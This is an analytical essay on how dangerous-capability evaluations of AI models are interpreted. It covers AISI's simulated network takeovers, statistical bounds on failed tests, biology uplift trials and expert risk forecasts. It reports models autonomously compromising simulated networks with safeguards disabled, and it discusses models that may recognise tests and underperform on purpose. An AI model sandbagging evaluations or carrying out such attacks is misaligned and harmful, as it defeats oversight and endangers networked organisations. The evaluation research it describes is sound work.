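Cyberattacks happen on computers, so a simulation can include much more of the pathway. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The model has to explore the network, steal passwords, take over one machine after another and copy sensitive data from a protected database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In the set-up that *How Inference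 Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes, the model gets a standard set of hacking tools, and evaluators track its progress through nine milestones so that they can measure how far an unfinished attack got.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had been offered only to selected partners, became the first model to finish the attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview's rise from 3 to 6 could be luck, because with so few attempts, two equally good versions would differ by at least that much at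 least a quarter of the time. But the newer version also completed a second simulation that no model had solved before, which suggests that the improvement was real.

The Last Ones lacked defences that real companies often have. Nobody monitored the network, it had no defensive software, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI had also planted a route through the network and given the model access to the network at the start. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them, but AISI could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

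AISI has since built a harder simulation, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12 and GPT-6 Astra 11 times out of 11 (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

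An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed Zero Energy every time, although The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that it nearly completes The Last Ones. A good result against an undefended network was therefore a poor guide to how that model would do against a better-protected one. (How much of the difference was due to the defences is unclear, because Zero Energy also has no planted route.)

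The Zero Energy simulation still lacks many features of a real network. Its machines had automatic protection, but no security team, human or AI, responded to the attack. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects login credentials because it worked badly in the simulation. The network was small, had no real users and did not use the cloud services that most organisations rely on. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside.

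In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency, warns that the results don't prove AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today". But he adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). These views are compatible, because AISI means that the models can probably do more than they did in the test, while Haigh is talking about attacks on an organisation that is defending itself.

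Evaluators can also use real systems as targets. Irregular, a company that tests AI models, worked with OpenAI on one such set of challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 (38%), compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the targets were real, the improvement is less likely to be a quirk of simulated networks. But the solve rate is not the probability that the model could break into a particular company.

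### What a success proves

A model that takes over a simulated network has shown that it can do at least that much, which Barnett and Thiergart (2024) call a lower bound in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. However, the result is direct evidence only about the particular combination of prompts, tools, time limits and targets used in the test. Barnett and Thiergart explain that if a model correctly answers 60% of the questions in a cybersecurity benchmark, one can predict a similar score on other questions from the same set, but the problems a real attacker faces don't come from that set. The score could be misleading in either direction, since an attacker might have better tools than the evaluators or a much harder target.

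The evaluators had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards for Zero Energy, so estimating the risk from the public versions requires knowing how often people get past those safeguards.

Part of a good score may come from the tools around the model. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model small enough to run on a laptop could find nine security flaws deliberately placed in a program. The model found all nine when it was combined with conventional security software and test inputs prepared by hand. Without the handmade parts, it pointed to the right line of code for two flaws and could not trigger any. Someone who saw only the first score might want to restrict the model, even though the result came almost entirely from ordinary software.

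Riegler and colleagues had refined their tools against these same nine flaws, so they don't treat the perfect score as an estimate of what the system could do elsewhere. A test of one small model also doesn't show that large models depend on their tools as much. The Astra models built or repaired some of their own tools in Zero Energy, so the evaluators contributed less to that result. But the surrounding software can matter for strong models too. Riegler and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues in which the same model's success rate on a benchmark ranged from 20% to 80%, depending on the software around it.

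Automated grading can introduce another error. Evaluators testing whether people can get past a model's safeguards often have a second AI model judge the answers. In one comparison by Riegler and colleagues, the automated judge counted 40% of the attempts against one model as successful, but a person who checked those answers found nothing in them that would help anyone cause harm. Only one person did the checking, and other automated graders using a stricter scoring guide put the harmful share between 1.9% and 11.6%. The true figure may not be zero, but 40% was far too high. The gap was much smaller for the other model they tested, so the error can also distort comparisons between models. Network simulations mostly avoid this problem because the model either obtains the target secret or doesn't.

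Benchmarks can also become too easy. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* that many early comparisons of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum. Mythos Preview was much better at writing working attacks, but the scores barely reflected this difference. A regulator who relied on them would have concluded that the two models were about equally dangerous.

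### What a failure proves

Suppose evaluators ask a model to do a dangerous task 100 times and it fails every time. To see what this rules out, let s be the probability that the model succeeds on any one attempt, and assume that the attempts are independent. The probability of n failures in a row is then (1 − s)^n. The 95% upper bound on s is the value at which such a run of failures would happen only 5% of the time:

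(1 − s)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − s) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When s is small, ln(1 − s) is close to −s, so

s ≈ 3/n

By what statisticians call the rule of three, a model that fails 100 times out of 100 could still have a success rate of 3%. An attacker who can try 100 times at that rate has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. How much this matters depends on the task. Someone looking for flaws in a copy of a program on their own computer can fail as often as they like, while someone attacking a guarded network may get caught on the second attempt.

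The table shows how many failures it takes to bring the bound down. The costs assume $85 per run, which is roughly what a long run of The Last Ones cost with Claude Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Failures in a row | Upper bound on the success rate | Cost of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | $850 |
| 100 | 3% | $8,500 |
| 300 | 1% | $25,500 |
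| 3,000 | 0.1% | $255,000 |

(The rule of three gives 30% for 10 failures, but the approximation is poor when s is that large, so the table uses the exact figure.) A large developer could afford any of these, at least for tasks that run on a computer. Laboratory tests are slower and far more expensive.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, find that several widely cited evaluations made too few attempts to support the policy claims that accompanied them. They also consider evaluators who test for several capabilities at once, which gives them more chances to be wrong. If evaluators test for ten capabilities and want 95% confidence in all ten bounds together, a standard correction divides the 5% allowance for error by ten. After n attempts with no successes, the upper bound on the success rate then rises from about 3/n to about 5.3/n, so 100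 failures on each task rule out only success rates above about 5%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi calculate that analysing results as they come in can reduce the number of attempts by up to 40% on average when the capability is absent.

More attempts tighten the bound only for the prompts and tools the evaluators used, so they don't help if the evaluators are using the model badly. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from 2024. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, could exploit only 5% of the software flaws of one common type. When other researchers gave it better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

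Time and computing budgets have a similar effect. For one set of short cyber tasks, AISI limits how much text a model can process and generate so it can compare models over time. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can no longer calculate how long a task they can handle. AISI says the limited scores understate what the models can do, but a reader who saw only the scores could easily mistake them for a maximum.

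If a model recognises a test and deliberately underperforms, its failures share a common cause, so the rule of three does not apply, even with many attempts. Barnett and Thiergart think further training might bring out a hidden ability if people can supply examples of the task, but not if the model has discovered a method of attack that humans don't know. OpenAI lists awareness of being evaluated among the limitations of its alignment tests of GPT-6 Astra. This makes it harder to assume that models cannot tell when they are being tested, but the tests concern how the model chooses to behave and are not evidence that it hid any dangerous capability.

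Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a failed evaluation is not, on its own, strong evidence that a model lacks a capability. This seems right if the worry is a government with its own experts and plenty of money. It is too pessimistic if the worry is an amateur, since Barnett and Thiergart also think evaluators can probably get more out of a model than amateurs can. If a skilled team with good tools and no safeguards fails 300 times, an amateur using the public version will probably fail too, at least until someone publishes a better method.

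### Whether safety is a property of the model

In a 2024 essay, *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it usually makes little sense to call a model safe or unsafe, because harm depends on who uses the model and in what circumstances. One of their examples is a fraudulent email that asks an employee to open a document before a deadline. Its text could be identical to an honest email's. The attachment or the linked web page makes it malicious, and the model doesn't have access to either. A model that refused to write anything a fraudster could use would also have to refuse many honest requests, so they think most defences against misuse belong outside the model.

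Riegler and colleagues found that the same small model could look highly capable or nearly useless depending on the software around it. CSIS says that the risk from a model can also vary greatly depending on whether a novice, a trained expert or a state-led weapons programme is using it, so a single score cannot describe the risk in all three cases.

Still, a model can contribute to harm only if it has the relevant capability. A model that can't find a way into a network can't help an attacker break in, though the attacker might get in by other means. A developer that removes or blocks this capability prevents its model from contributing, even if every other condition for an attack is in place. It can do this without waiting for thousands of companies to fix their networks or for every DNA supplier to check its orders.

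Circumstances also matter more for some hazards than for others. The more of the work a model does alone, the fewer other conditions have to be met for harm to occur. In Zero Energy, the models planned and carried out the whole attack without human help, although a real attacker would still have to get them into a network and avoid detection. A person would need materials, a laboratory and enough skill to use the virology model's advice. Honest and fraudulent emails can look the same, but hardly anyone has an innocent reason to ask for complete instructions for making a biological weapon.

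Both sides can accept some restrictions on models. Riegler and colleagues argue that capability belongs to the whole system, but they still consider limits on access to models necessary and object only to treating them as sufficient. They say the best argument for such limits is that it is hard to find everything a model can do, so a developer can't be sure what other people will get its model to do.

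### Restrictions that test results can support

In the invented epidemic example, safeguards were worthwhile if the probability of an epidemic was above 0.4%, and going further by withdrawing the model was worthwhile only above 48%. Someone could reasonably conclude from a high score on a virology test that the probability is above 0.4%, but hardly that it is above 48%, because the test covers only a small part of the pathway to an epidemic.

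Test scores can support measures that impose little burden and are easy to reverse, such as reporting duties, more realistic tests and filters on a narrow range of requests. A filter can be worthwhile even if most of the pathway to harm is uncertain, as long as the model can provide dangerous help and the filter rarely blocks legitimate work. Evaluators should check both conditions and whether people can get around the filter. They should use graders that can tell harmful answers from harmless ones.

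The cyber results can support a somewhat stronger conclusion. A model that takes over a hardened network in every run, for a few hundred dollars, can do most of the technical work of an attack by itself. This is a good reason to let only vetted users use a version without safeguards, even though nobody has shown that the model could beat a competent security team. Vetting is better than a ban here because defenders can use the same capability to find and fix weaknesses in their systems.

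Test scores alone are a poor basis for withdrawing a model or halting its training, partly because attackers may soon have a substitute. In July 2026 AISI found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on its cyber tests. If that gap persists, withdrawing a closed model may give defenders only a few months to prepare. Those months could be valuable, but no one can tell from a test score whether they justify withdrawing the model.

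A high score on a dangerous-capability test is a good reason to delay publishing a model's weights for a few months while evaluators try better tools and more realistic targets, because the developer can end the delay whenever the results justify it but cannot take back published weights. A permanent ban would need evidence about the benefits people would lose and the other models available to attackers. A low score is a reason to publish only if the evaluators made enough attempts and tried hard to get the best out of the model, because anyone can keep looking for a better method once the weights are public.

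## What controlled trials with people show

To find out whether a model that scores well on tests also helps people, researchers can give it to some participants but not others and compare how they do. Companies and independent researchers have published about a dozen of these uplift trials. AI help made beginners much better at solving biology problems on a computer. It improved written attack plans in some trials but not in others. In the largest laboratory trial, it made no detectable difference to how many people completed the main tasks.

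### How an uplift trial works

To test the virology model, researchers might recruit 150 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assign them to a group that can use AI or a control group that can't. If people chose their own group, the keenest or most skilled might choose AI, and researchers couldn't tell whether AI had caused any difference in the results. The control group can use the internet, because an attacker without the model would still have a search engine.

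Both groups attempt a safe substitute for the dangerous task, such as producing a harmless virus. Before the trial starts, the researchers record what will count as success and how they will analyse the results. Otherwise they could try twenty measures and report only the one that gave the result they wanted. The people who score the work should not know which group produced it.

Controlled trials with people test only the know-how part of the pathway to harm. A planning trial shows whether people can write down the steps, and a laboratory trial shows whether they can carry out some of them. Neither can show how many people would try, how easily they could get materials or how well defences would work. Paid volunteers also differ from attackers, who might have years to practise and a much stronger motive.

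### Written attack plans

The first trials used written plans, which are easy to produce and harm nobody as long as they stay private. In January 2024 RAND, an American research institute, published an exercise in which 15 teams planned a biological attack. Some had only the internet, and others also had a language model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists the results of nine such comparisons and gives RAND's as a ratio of 0.94, which means that experts rated the AI-assisted plans slightly less viable than the others. With only four to six teams in each condition, chance could easily have produced a gap that small, and could also have hidden a considerable benefit. The models dated from the summer of 2023, and some teams lost time because the models refused requests.

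OpenAI published a trial with 100 people in the same month. Half were biologists with doctorates, and half were students who had taken some biology. They did research tasks related to creating a biological threat, using either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes the result as at most a mild uplift that was not statistically significant. Experts who had GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than experts who didn't, and students who had it scored 0.25 points higher than those who didn't. With 25 people in each group, either gain could be due to chance, but the larger gain among experts is a reason to test experts as well as beginners.

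By 2025 some trials had clearly found that models helped participants. In Anthropic's May 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4, people drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons, and those with the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those without it. The difference was statistically significant, and the trial contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stronger safeguards to the model. The same trial tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose ratios of 1.7 and 1.5 were not significant.

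The 2.5 ratio compares marks for written plans, so it does not mean that an attacker would be 2.5 times as likely to succeed. A plan that earns 60% of the marks may still contain a mistake that makes it useless. Vaccaro and colleagues also found no sample size or public data for this trial. The ratios are unstable too. Anthropic's documentation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reported a significant ratio of 2.1 on the same kind of task, but the model's ratio was only 1.5 in the later trial with Opus 4.

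*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger planning trial at Amazon. Its 527 participants, who had little or no training in their assigned field, planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks for a fictional attacker. Except in the nuclear scenarios, the attacker worked alone, had $7,500 and wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. Some participants had an AI model from the start, some never had it, and some wrote a plan without it, then revised the plan with it. At least two technical and two operational experts rated each plan without knowing whether the participant had used AI.

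The model, an unreleased one that Gupta and colleagues do not name, provided what they call material uplift only for radiological attacks. The effect was smallest in biology, where experts put the average chance that an AI-assisted plan would deliver a weapon at about 7%. (Amazon then retrained the model and updated its content filters, and in a second round of testing the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.)

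Amazon's definition of material uplift is demanding, however. On at least one measure, the improvement had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale, for both new and revised plans. Gupta and colleagues also applied a strict correction for testing many measures at once, which reduces false positives but makes real effects easier to miss. In chemistry, the model improved the operational side of revised plans, but the result still didn't meet the definition. The finding of "no material uplift" in biology therefore doesn't rule out some benefit from the model.

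In a later Anthropic trial of a 2026 model, reported with Claude Mythos Preview, 33 biologists with doctorates planned a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with AI earned 64% of the available marks, against 37% for those with only the internet. The graders did not consider even the best plans fully workable. The ratio between the two scores, about 1.7, is smaller than Opus 4's, but experts start from a higher baseline, and their remaining mistakes may be easier to correct.

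Trials of people attempting cyberattacks are scarcer. Meta had 62 internal volunteers attempt a hacking challenge with and without one of its Llama models and reported no significant difference, though it published no data. Such trials matter less once a model can take over a simulated network by itself, because a person's lack of skill is then no longer the obstacle.

### Biology problems on a computer

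In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Participants with AI could consult several mid-2025 models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it, or about 3.4 times as high. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is the ratio of the odds of a correct answer.

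On the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts score about 22%, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it. On the test of pathogens that could be used as weapons, their score rose from 10.4% to 41.3% with AI, again higher than the experts' score. Novices using AI still often did worse than the models alone, which suggests that people sometimes discarded good answers or asked poor questions.

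There was no gain on one long virology design task, where novices scored 58% without AI and 53% with it. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the scientific paper that contained the method, and they suspect that this removed most of the advantage. If so, the models' main contribution to that kind of task is finding the right source. (Part of the instructions was also missing, and some models refused to answer, so this result is less reliable than the others.)

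The study found a large effect, but it has weaknesses. The results on the written and multiple-choice tests come from only ten people, each of whom answered many questions. They alternated between having AI and not having it, so the assignment was not random. Zhang and colleagues also report that about 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. But many of the questions may have resembled ordinary biology, so that figure is weak evidence of how well safeguards would stop someone who asked openly for help with a weapon.

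### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, went beyond written answers by testing people in a laboratory in Massachusetts. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. Participants attended 39 four-hour sessions from June to August 2025. The AI group could use any of the then-current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous biology turned off.

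Together, the tasks resembled building a virus from a known genetic sequence, but with harmless materials. Participants started with a warm-up in measuring tiny volumes of liquid. In the core sequence of three tasks, they had to keep human cells alive over several generations, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a harmless virus. A fifth task was to measure how much RNA a sample contained. Participants received goals but no instructions, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

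Hong and colleagues chose the main outcome in advance: completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the figures for each task in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
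| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| DNA assembly | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The difference in success at cell culture was nearly statistically significant among all participants, and it was significant among those who attended at least 35 sessions (80% with AI against 63% without). With several tasks and two ways of counting participants, one significant result could be luck. But people with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, and when Hong and colleagues divided the four later tasks into 22 steps, the AI group was ahead on 21 of them.

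After seeing how few people had succeeded, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 85% probability of at least some benefit. For the core sequence as a whole, the estimate was 1.32, and that range also included no effect. These figures suggest a modest benefit, but an analysis chosen afterwards deserves less weight than the one planned beforehand.

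The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Participants didn't have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials from outside, and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into one continuous project. The virus they made is easier to produce than influenza. In other ways the trial may have understated what AI can do. Participants got four hours of training in using the models, 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image, and they could not ask other people for help. (The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, paid for part of the work. Its representative advised on the study, but funders had no authority over the design.)

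### How large an effect the trial could have missed

Researchers usually plan for enough participants to give a trial an 80% or 90% chance, called its power, of detecting an effect they care about. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The tasks were much harder than expected, and with only nine successes in total, the trial had far less power than planned.

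The smallest difference it could reliably detect follows from a standard approximation. Let p₀ be the success rate without AI, p₁ the rate with it, and n the number of people in each group. For 80% power, the two rates must satisfy

p₁ − p₀ = (1.645 + 0.842) × √[(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)) / n]

The first number, 1.645, limits false alarms to 5% when researchers test only for an improvement, as Hong and colleagues did. The second, 0.842, provides the 80% power. The square root is the typical size of a chance difference between the groups. If p₀ is 6.6% and n is 76, p₁ is about 20%. The square root is then 0.054, and multiplying it by 2.487, the sum of 1.645 and 0.842, gives 0.134, the gap between 6.6% and 20%. A test for a difference in either direction uses 1.96 instead of 1.645, which raises p₁ to about 22%.

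The trial could therefore have reliably detected an effect only if AI had at least tripled the success rate. The next table applies the same approximation to other possible effects.

| True success rate with AI | Increase over 6.6% | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 times | About 20% |
| 13% | 2 times | About 40% |
| 20% | 3 times | About 80% |
| 26% | 4 times | About 95% |
| 33% | 5 times | Over 99% |

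Hong and colleagues similarly calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would mean a success rate of about 12%.

The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. (The pooled estimate's range also ends at 2.62, by coincidence.) The data therefore fit poorly with AI tripling the success rate, but they are compatible with AI doubling it, having no effect, or making people considerably less likely to finish.

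Much of this uncertainty comes from the control group, whose true success rate is also poorly known. The AI group's success rate is easier to estimate. Four of its 77 members succeeded, which gives a 95% upper limit of about 13% for the true rate. So even with unfiltered models and an equipped laboratory, the great majority of similar people would fail the core sequence within eight weeks. But 5 of 76 novices succeeded with only the internet, so officials who assumed that no beginner could do this work were wrong.

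To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, a trial would need about 250 people in each group. This would be expensive but feasible. One of the trial's authors put its cost at $1.9 million in a commentary published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Most of the costs are fixed, and adding another model is easy once participants have been recruited, but a larger trial would have to recruit and pay more people. The author considers the shortage of people who can run such trials a bigger obstacle than cost.

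### Why computer and laboratory results differ

A model can write most of a plan or a test answer, which a person need only copy. But in a laboratory, someone has to notice that the cells look unhealthy and work out why. Novices may not recognise bad advice or know what to ask next. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trials' outcome measures also differ in sensitivity. A grader can give a plan 40% or 60%, so a small improvement changes the score. The laboratory trial's main outcome was all or nothing, so a participant who finished two core tasks and nearly finished the third counted as a failure. Some of the contrast between the trials is therefore due to measurement. The small advantages on 21 of 22 steps are consistent with this.

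Among the individual tasks, AI seemed to help most with cell culture, which experts had expected to depend heavily on practical skill. It didn't help people finish the DNA assembly, where models often gave them incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Neither result fits neatly with the idea that AI can supply knowledge but not manual skill. Better models could stop making the mistakes in DNA assembly even if users' manual skill didn't improve, so a result that depends on those mistakes is likely to go out of date sooner than one that depends on users' lack of skill.

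Planning trials do not always find uplift either. Amazon found the least uplift in biology, where Anthropic had found an uplift ratio of 2.5. The companies used different models, participants and rules for counting an effect, so nobody can tell which of these differences explains the disagreement.

### A proposal to measure uplift routinely

Vaccaro and colleagues want harmful capability uplift to become a core measure of AI safety, reported as routinely as benchmark scores. They define it as a ratio,

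U = performance of people with AI / performance of people without AI

where the people without AI still have ordinary tools such as web search. A value of 1 means no uplift. If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody succeeds with it, U is infinite, and they would treat this as a warning that calls for the closest scrutiny. They also want a third condition in which the AI works alone. Zhang and colleagues' results show why this is useful, since without it nobody would have noticed that many novices did worse than the models they were using.

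Trials are commonly designed with a 20% chance of missing a real effect (80% power) and a 5% chance of reporting a false one. Vaccaro and colleagues think these priorities should be reversed when the effect could contribute to a catastrophe. They recommend at least 95% power to detect the smallest uplift that would matter, and suggest a ratio of 5 as an example. They also ask researchers to report results without strict corrections for multiple tests, because these can hide real risks.

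If a trial finds no significant effect, they want researchers to use an equivalence test before claiming safety. Researchers set the largest uplift they would consider harmless, and may claim that the uplift is acceptably small only if the data rule out anything larger. The laboratory trial's interval ends at 2.62, so by this standard it can support the claim that AI did not multiply success by 5, but not the claim that AI did not double it. The trial also had the recommended power for a ratio of 5. Whether it was large enough therefore depends on how much uplift people are willing to accept, which is a value judgement of the kind Rudner described.

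A fivefold threshold seems too high for some purposes. In the hypothetical epidemic example, doubling the attacker's know-how would double the chance of an epidemic, and a filter with few drawbacks could be worthwhile at well below a fivefold increase. Researchers would need almost 900 participants to have 95% power to detect a doubling from the trial's 6.6% baseline.

The ratio also doesn't show the starting success rate. It equals 5 whether success rises from 0.1% to 0.5% or from 10% to 50%, though the second rise would add a hundred times as many capable people. If nobody in the control group succeeds, one lucky participant in the AI group could make the ratio infinite. A ratio of marks also measures something different from a ratio of completed experiments, even though Vaccaro and colleagues value the ratio because it allows comparisons between tasks. Regulators would do better to ask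 for both success rates and the range of uncertainty, which Vaccaro and colleagues also want developers to publish.

One proposal is to predict uplift from benchmark scores, so that not every release needs a new trial, and to reserve trials for spot checks and for cases where the predicted uplift is worrying. This might work eventually, but there are still few trials to show how benchmark scores relate to uplift, and the laboratory trial gave a very different impression from the benchmarks that would have to predict its results.

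### Two readings of the null results

The trials that found no significant effect give critics of restrictions a reasonable argument. The laboratory trial gave participants strong models without filters, a well-equipped laboratory and weeks to practise. If AI had turned beginners into competent virologists, the trial would have shown it. According to METR's commentary, the result surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had made predictions, and several lowered their estimates of the risk. Anyone who had supported withdrawing these models because of their virology scores should also have become less confident.

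The opposite reading is that the trials set only a loose limit, and that this limit applies to models developers have since replaced. Four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running, and participants received the last of them only near the end. The results appeared in February 2026, about six months after the final session, and by October even the newest model in the trial was more than a year old. The commentary also suggests that such trials may underestimate what people will do with a model once they have learned to use it well and others have built tools around it.

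Because a new model is seldom worse at biology than the one it replaces, evidence that AI helps people mostly stays relevant, while a null result loses value with each generation. If Claude Opus 4 helped people write better plans, its successors without safeguards probably would too. Mid-2025 models did not help many more novices finish the core sequence, but that is much weaker evidence about models from late 2026. Researchers can still use the baseline, since they now know roughly how often novices succeed without AI. If a future trial of the same size found a gain of 15 percentage points, they could therefore be fairly confident that it was real.

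Both readings are partly right. For mid-2025 models, the laboratory trial is good evidence against expensive measures based on the fear that beginners would suddenly be able to build viruses. It is weak evidence against filters, which could be worthwhile even if AI only doubled a beginner's chances. It also provides little reassurance about experts, who did not take part. Zhang and colleagues want developers and governments either to show that released models do not make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or to strengthen safeguards considerably. Their results justify concern about knowledge, but such a broad demand also needs support from laboratory work.

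METR's commentary recommends that developers build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, because good filters take months to develop and early use helps developers reduce mistaken refusals. It proposes large trials about every six months, with benchmarks to cover the releases in between. The proposal covers only releases that a developer can reverse at least in part, so for published weights the trial would have to happen before release.

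## What expert forecasts and risk models show

A controlled trial can show that AI makes beginners better at growing cells, but not how much more likely it makes an epidemic. To estimate this, researchers have asked experts how likely a disaster would be if AI reached a stated level of ability. They have also built risk models, which list the steps leading to harm and assign a number to each. In biology, the central estimates suggest that capable AI without safeguards could raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from a fraction of a percent to around 1%. These estimates are very uncertain, and much of the uncertainty comes from questions that cannot be answered by testing AI systems.

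### Multiplying along the pathway

Chin (2025) observes in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that people mostly discuss catastrophic AI risks in vague terms, without the concrete steps by which a capability would lead to harm. A risk model starts with those steps. Suppose ten people a year try to start an epidemic. Each has a probability of 0.1 of mastering the know-how, 0.2 of getting the materials, 0.05 of producing and releasing a working pathogen, and 0.3 of causing an outbreak that defences fail to contain. The expected number of epidemics a year is then

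10 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.003

or one every 333 years. To estimate the effect of an AI system, analysts change only the steps that it affects. If it doubles the chance of mastering the know-how, the total doubles to 0.006, or one every 167 years.

A step that AI doesn't affect can keep the expected number of epidemics low. If the chance of producing and releasing the pathogen were 0.0005 instead of 0.05, an AI system that completely solved two of the four problems, know-how and materials, would still leave only 0.0015 expected epidemics a year, half the original total.

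Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one applies to people who have already completed the earlier steps. Using averages across all attackers can give the wrong total, because someone who is good at one step is often good at the next. Suppose one attacker in ten is a trained virologist who always gets through the first two steps, while the other nine never master the know-how but get the materials 11% of the time. The averages are still 10% and 20%, which multiply to 2%, but the actual chance of completing both steps is 10%, so the total is five times as high. AI can also help with several steps at once, and a system that doubled all four probabilities would multiply the total by 16.

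Analysts can model linked events with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it, but someone still has to supply the probabilities. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), a report from the University of California, Berkeley, explores this approach for cyberattacks, with phishing as a case study.

### What experts expected

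For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. Participants then estimated the probability again under 13 hypothetical AI capabilities. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

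Most participants thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

The experts also estimated how safeguards would change the risk. Their median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if developers also kept model weights private and protected their models against jailbreaks, and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the safeguards would remove about two-thirds of the total risk and almost nine-tenths of the increase. However, the screening happens outside the AI system, and keeping model weights private would be hard to achieve because open-weight models are only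 a few months behind the best closed ones.

The forecast doesn't quite support the conclusion that o3 raised the annual risk to 1.5%. Forecasters who expected AI to match the virologists in the 2030s may have pictured a system that was also much better at everything else, and o3 did not necessarily have those other abilities when it reached the score. In a later survey, conducted after o3 had matched the virologists, 77 forecasters again gave a median of 0.3% for a similar outbreak in 2028. The comparison is rough because the participants and the exact question were different, but it suggests that forecasters did not think the risk had risen fivefold once AI passed the milestone.

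### Forecasts compared with a trial

Unusually, part of the later survey could be checked, because its participants predicted the results of Active Site's 2025 laboratory trial. In that trial, novices attempted three core tasks with or without AI. The table gives the median predictions for novices completing all three, as reported by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*

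| | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
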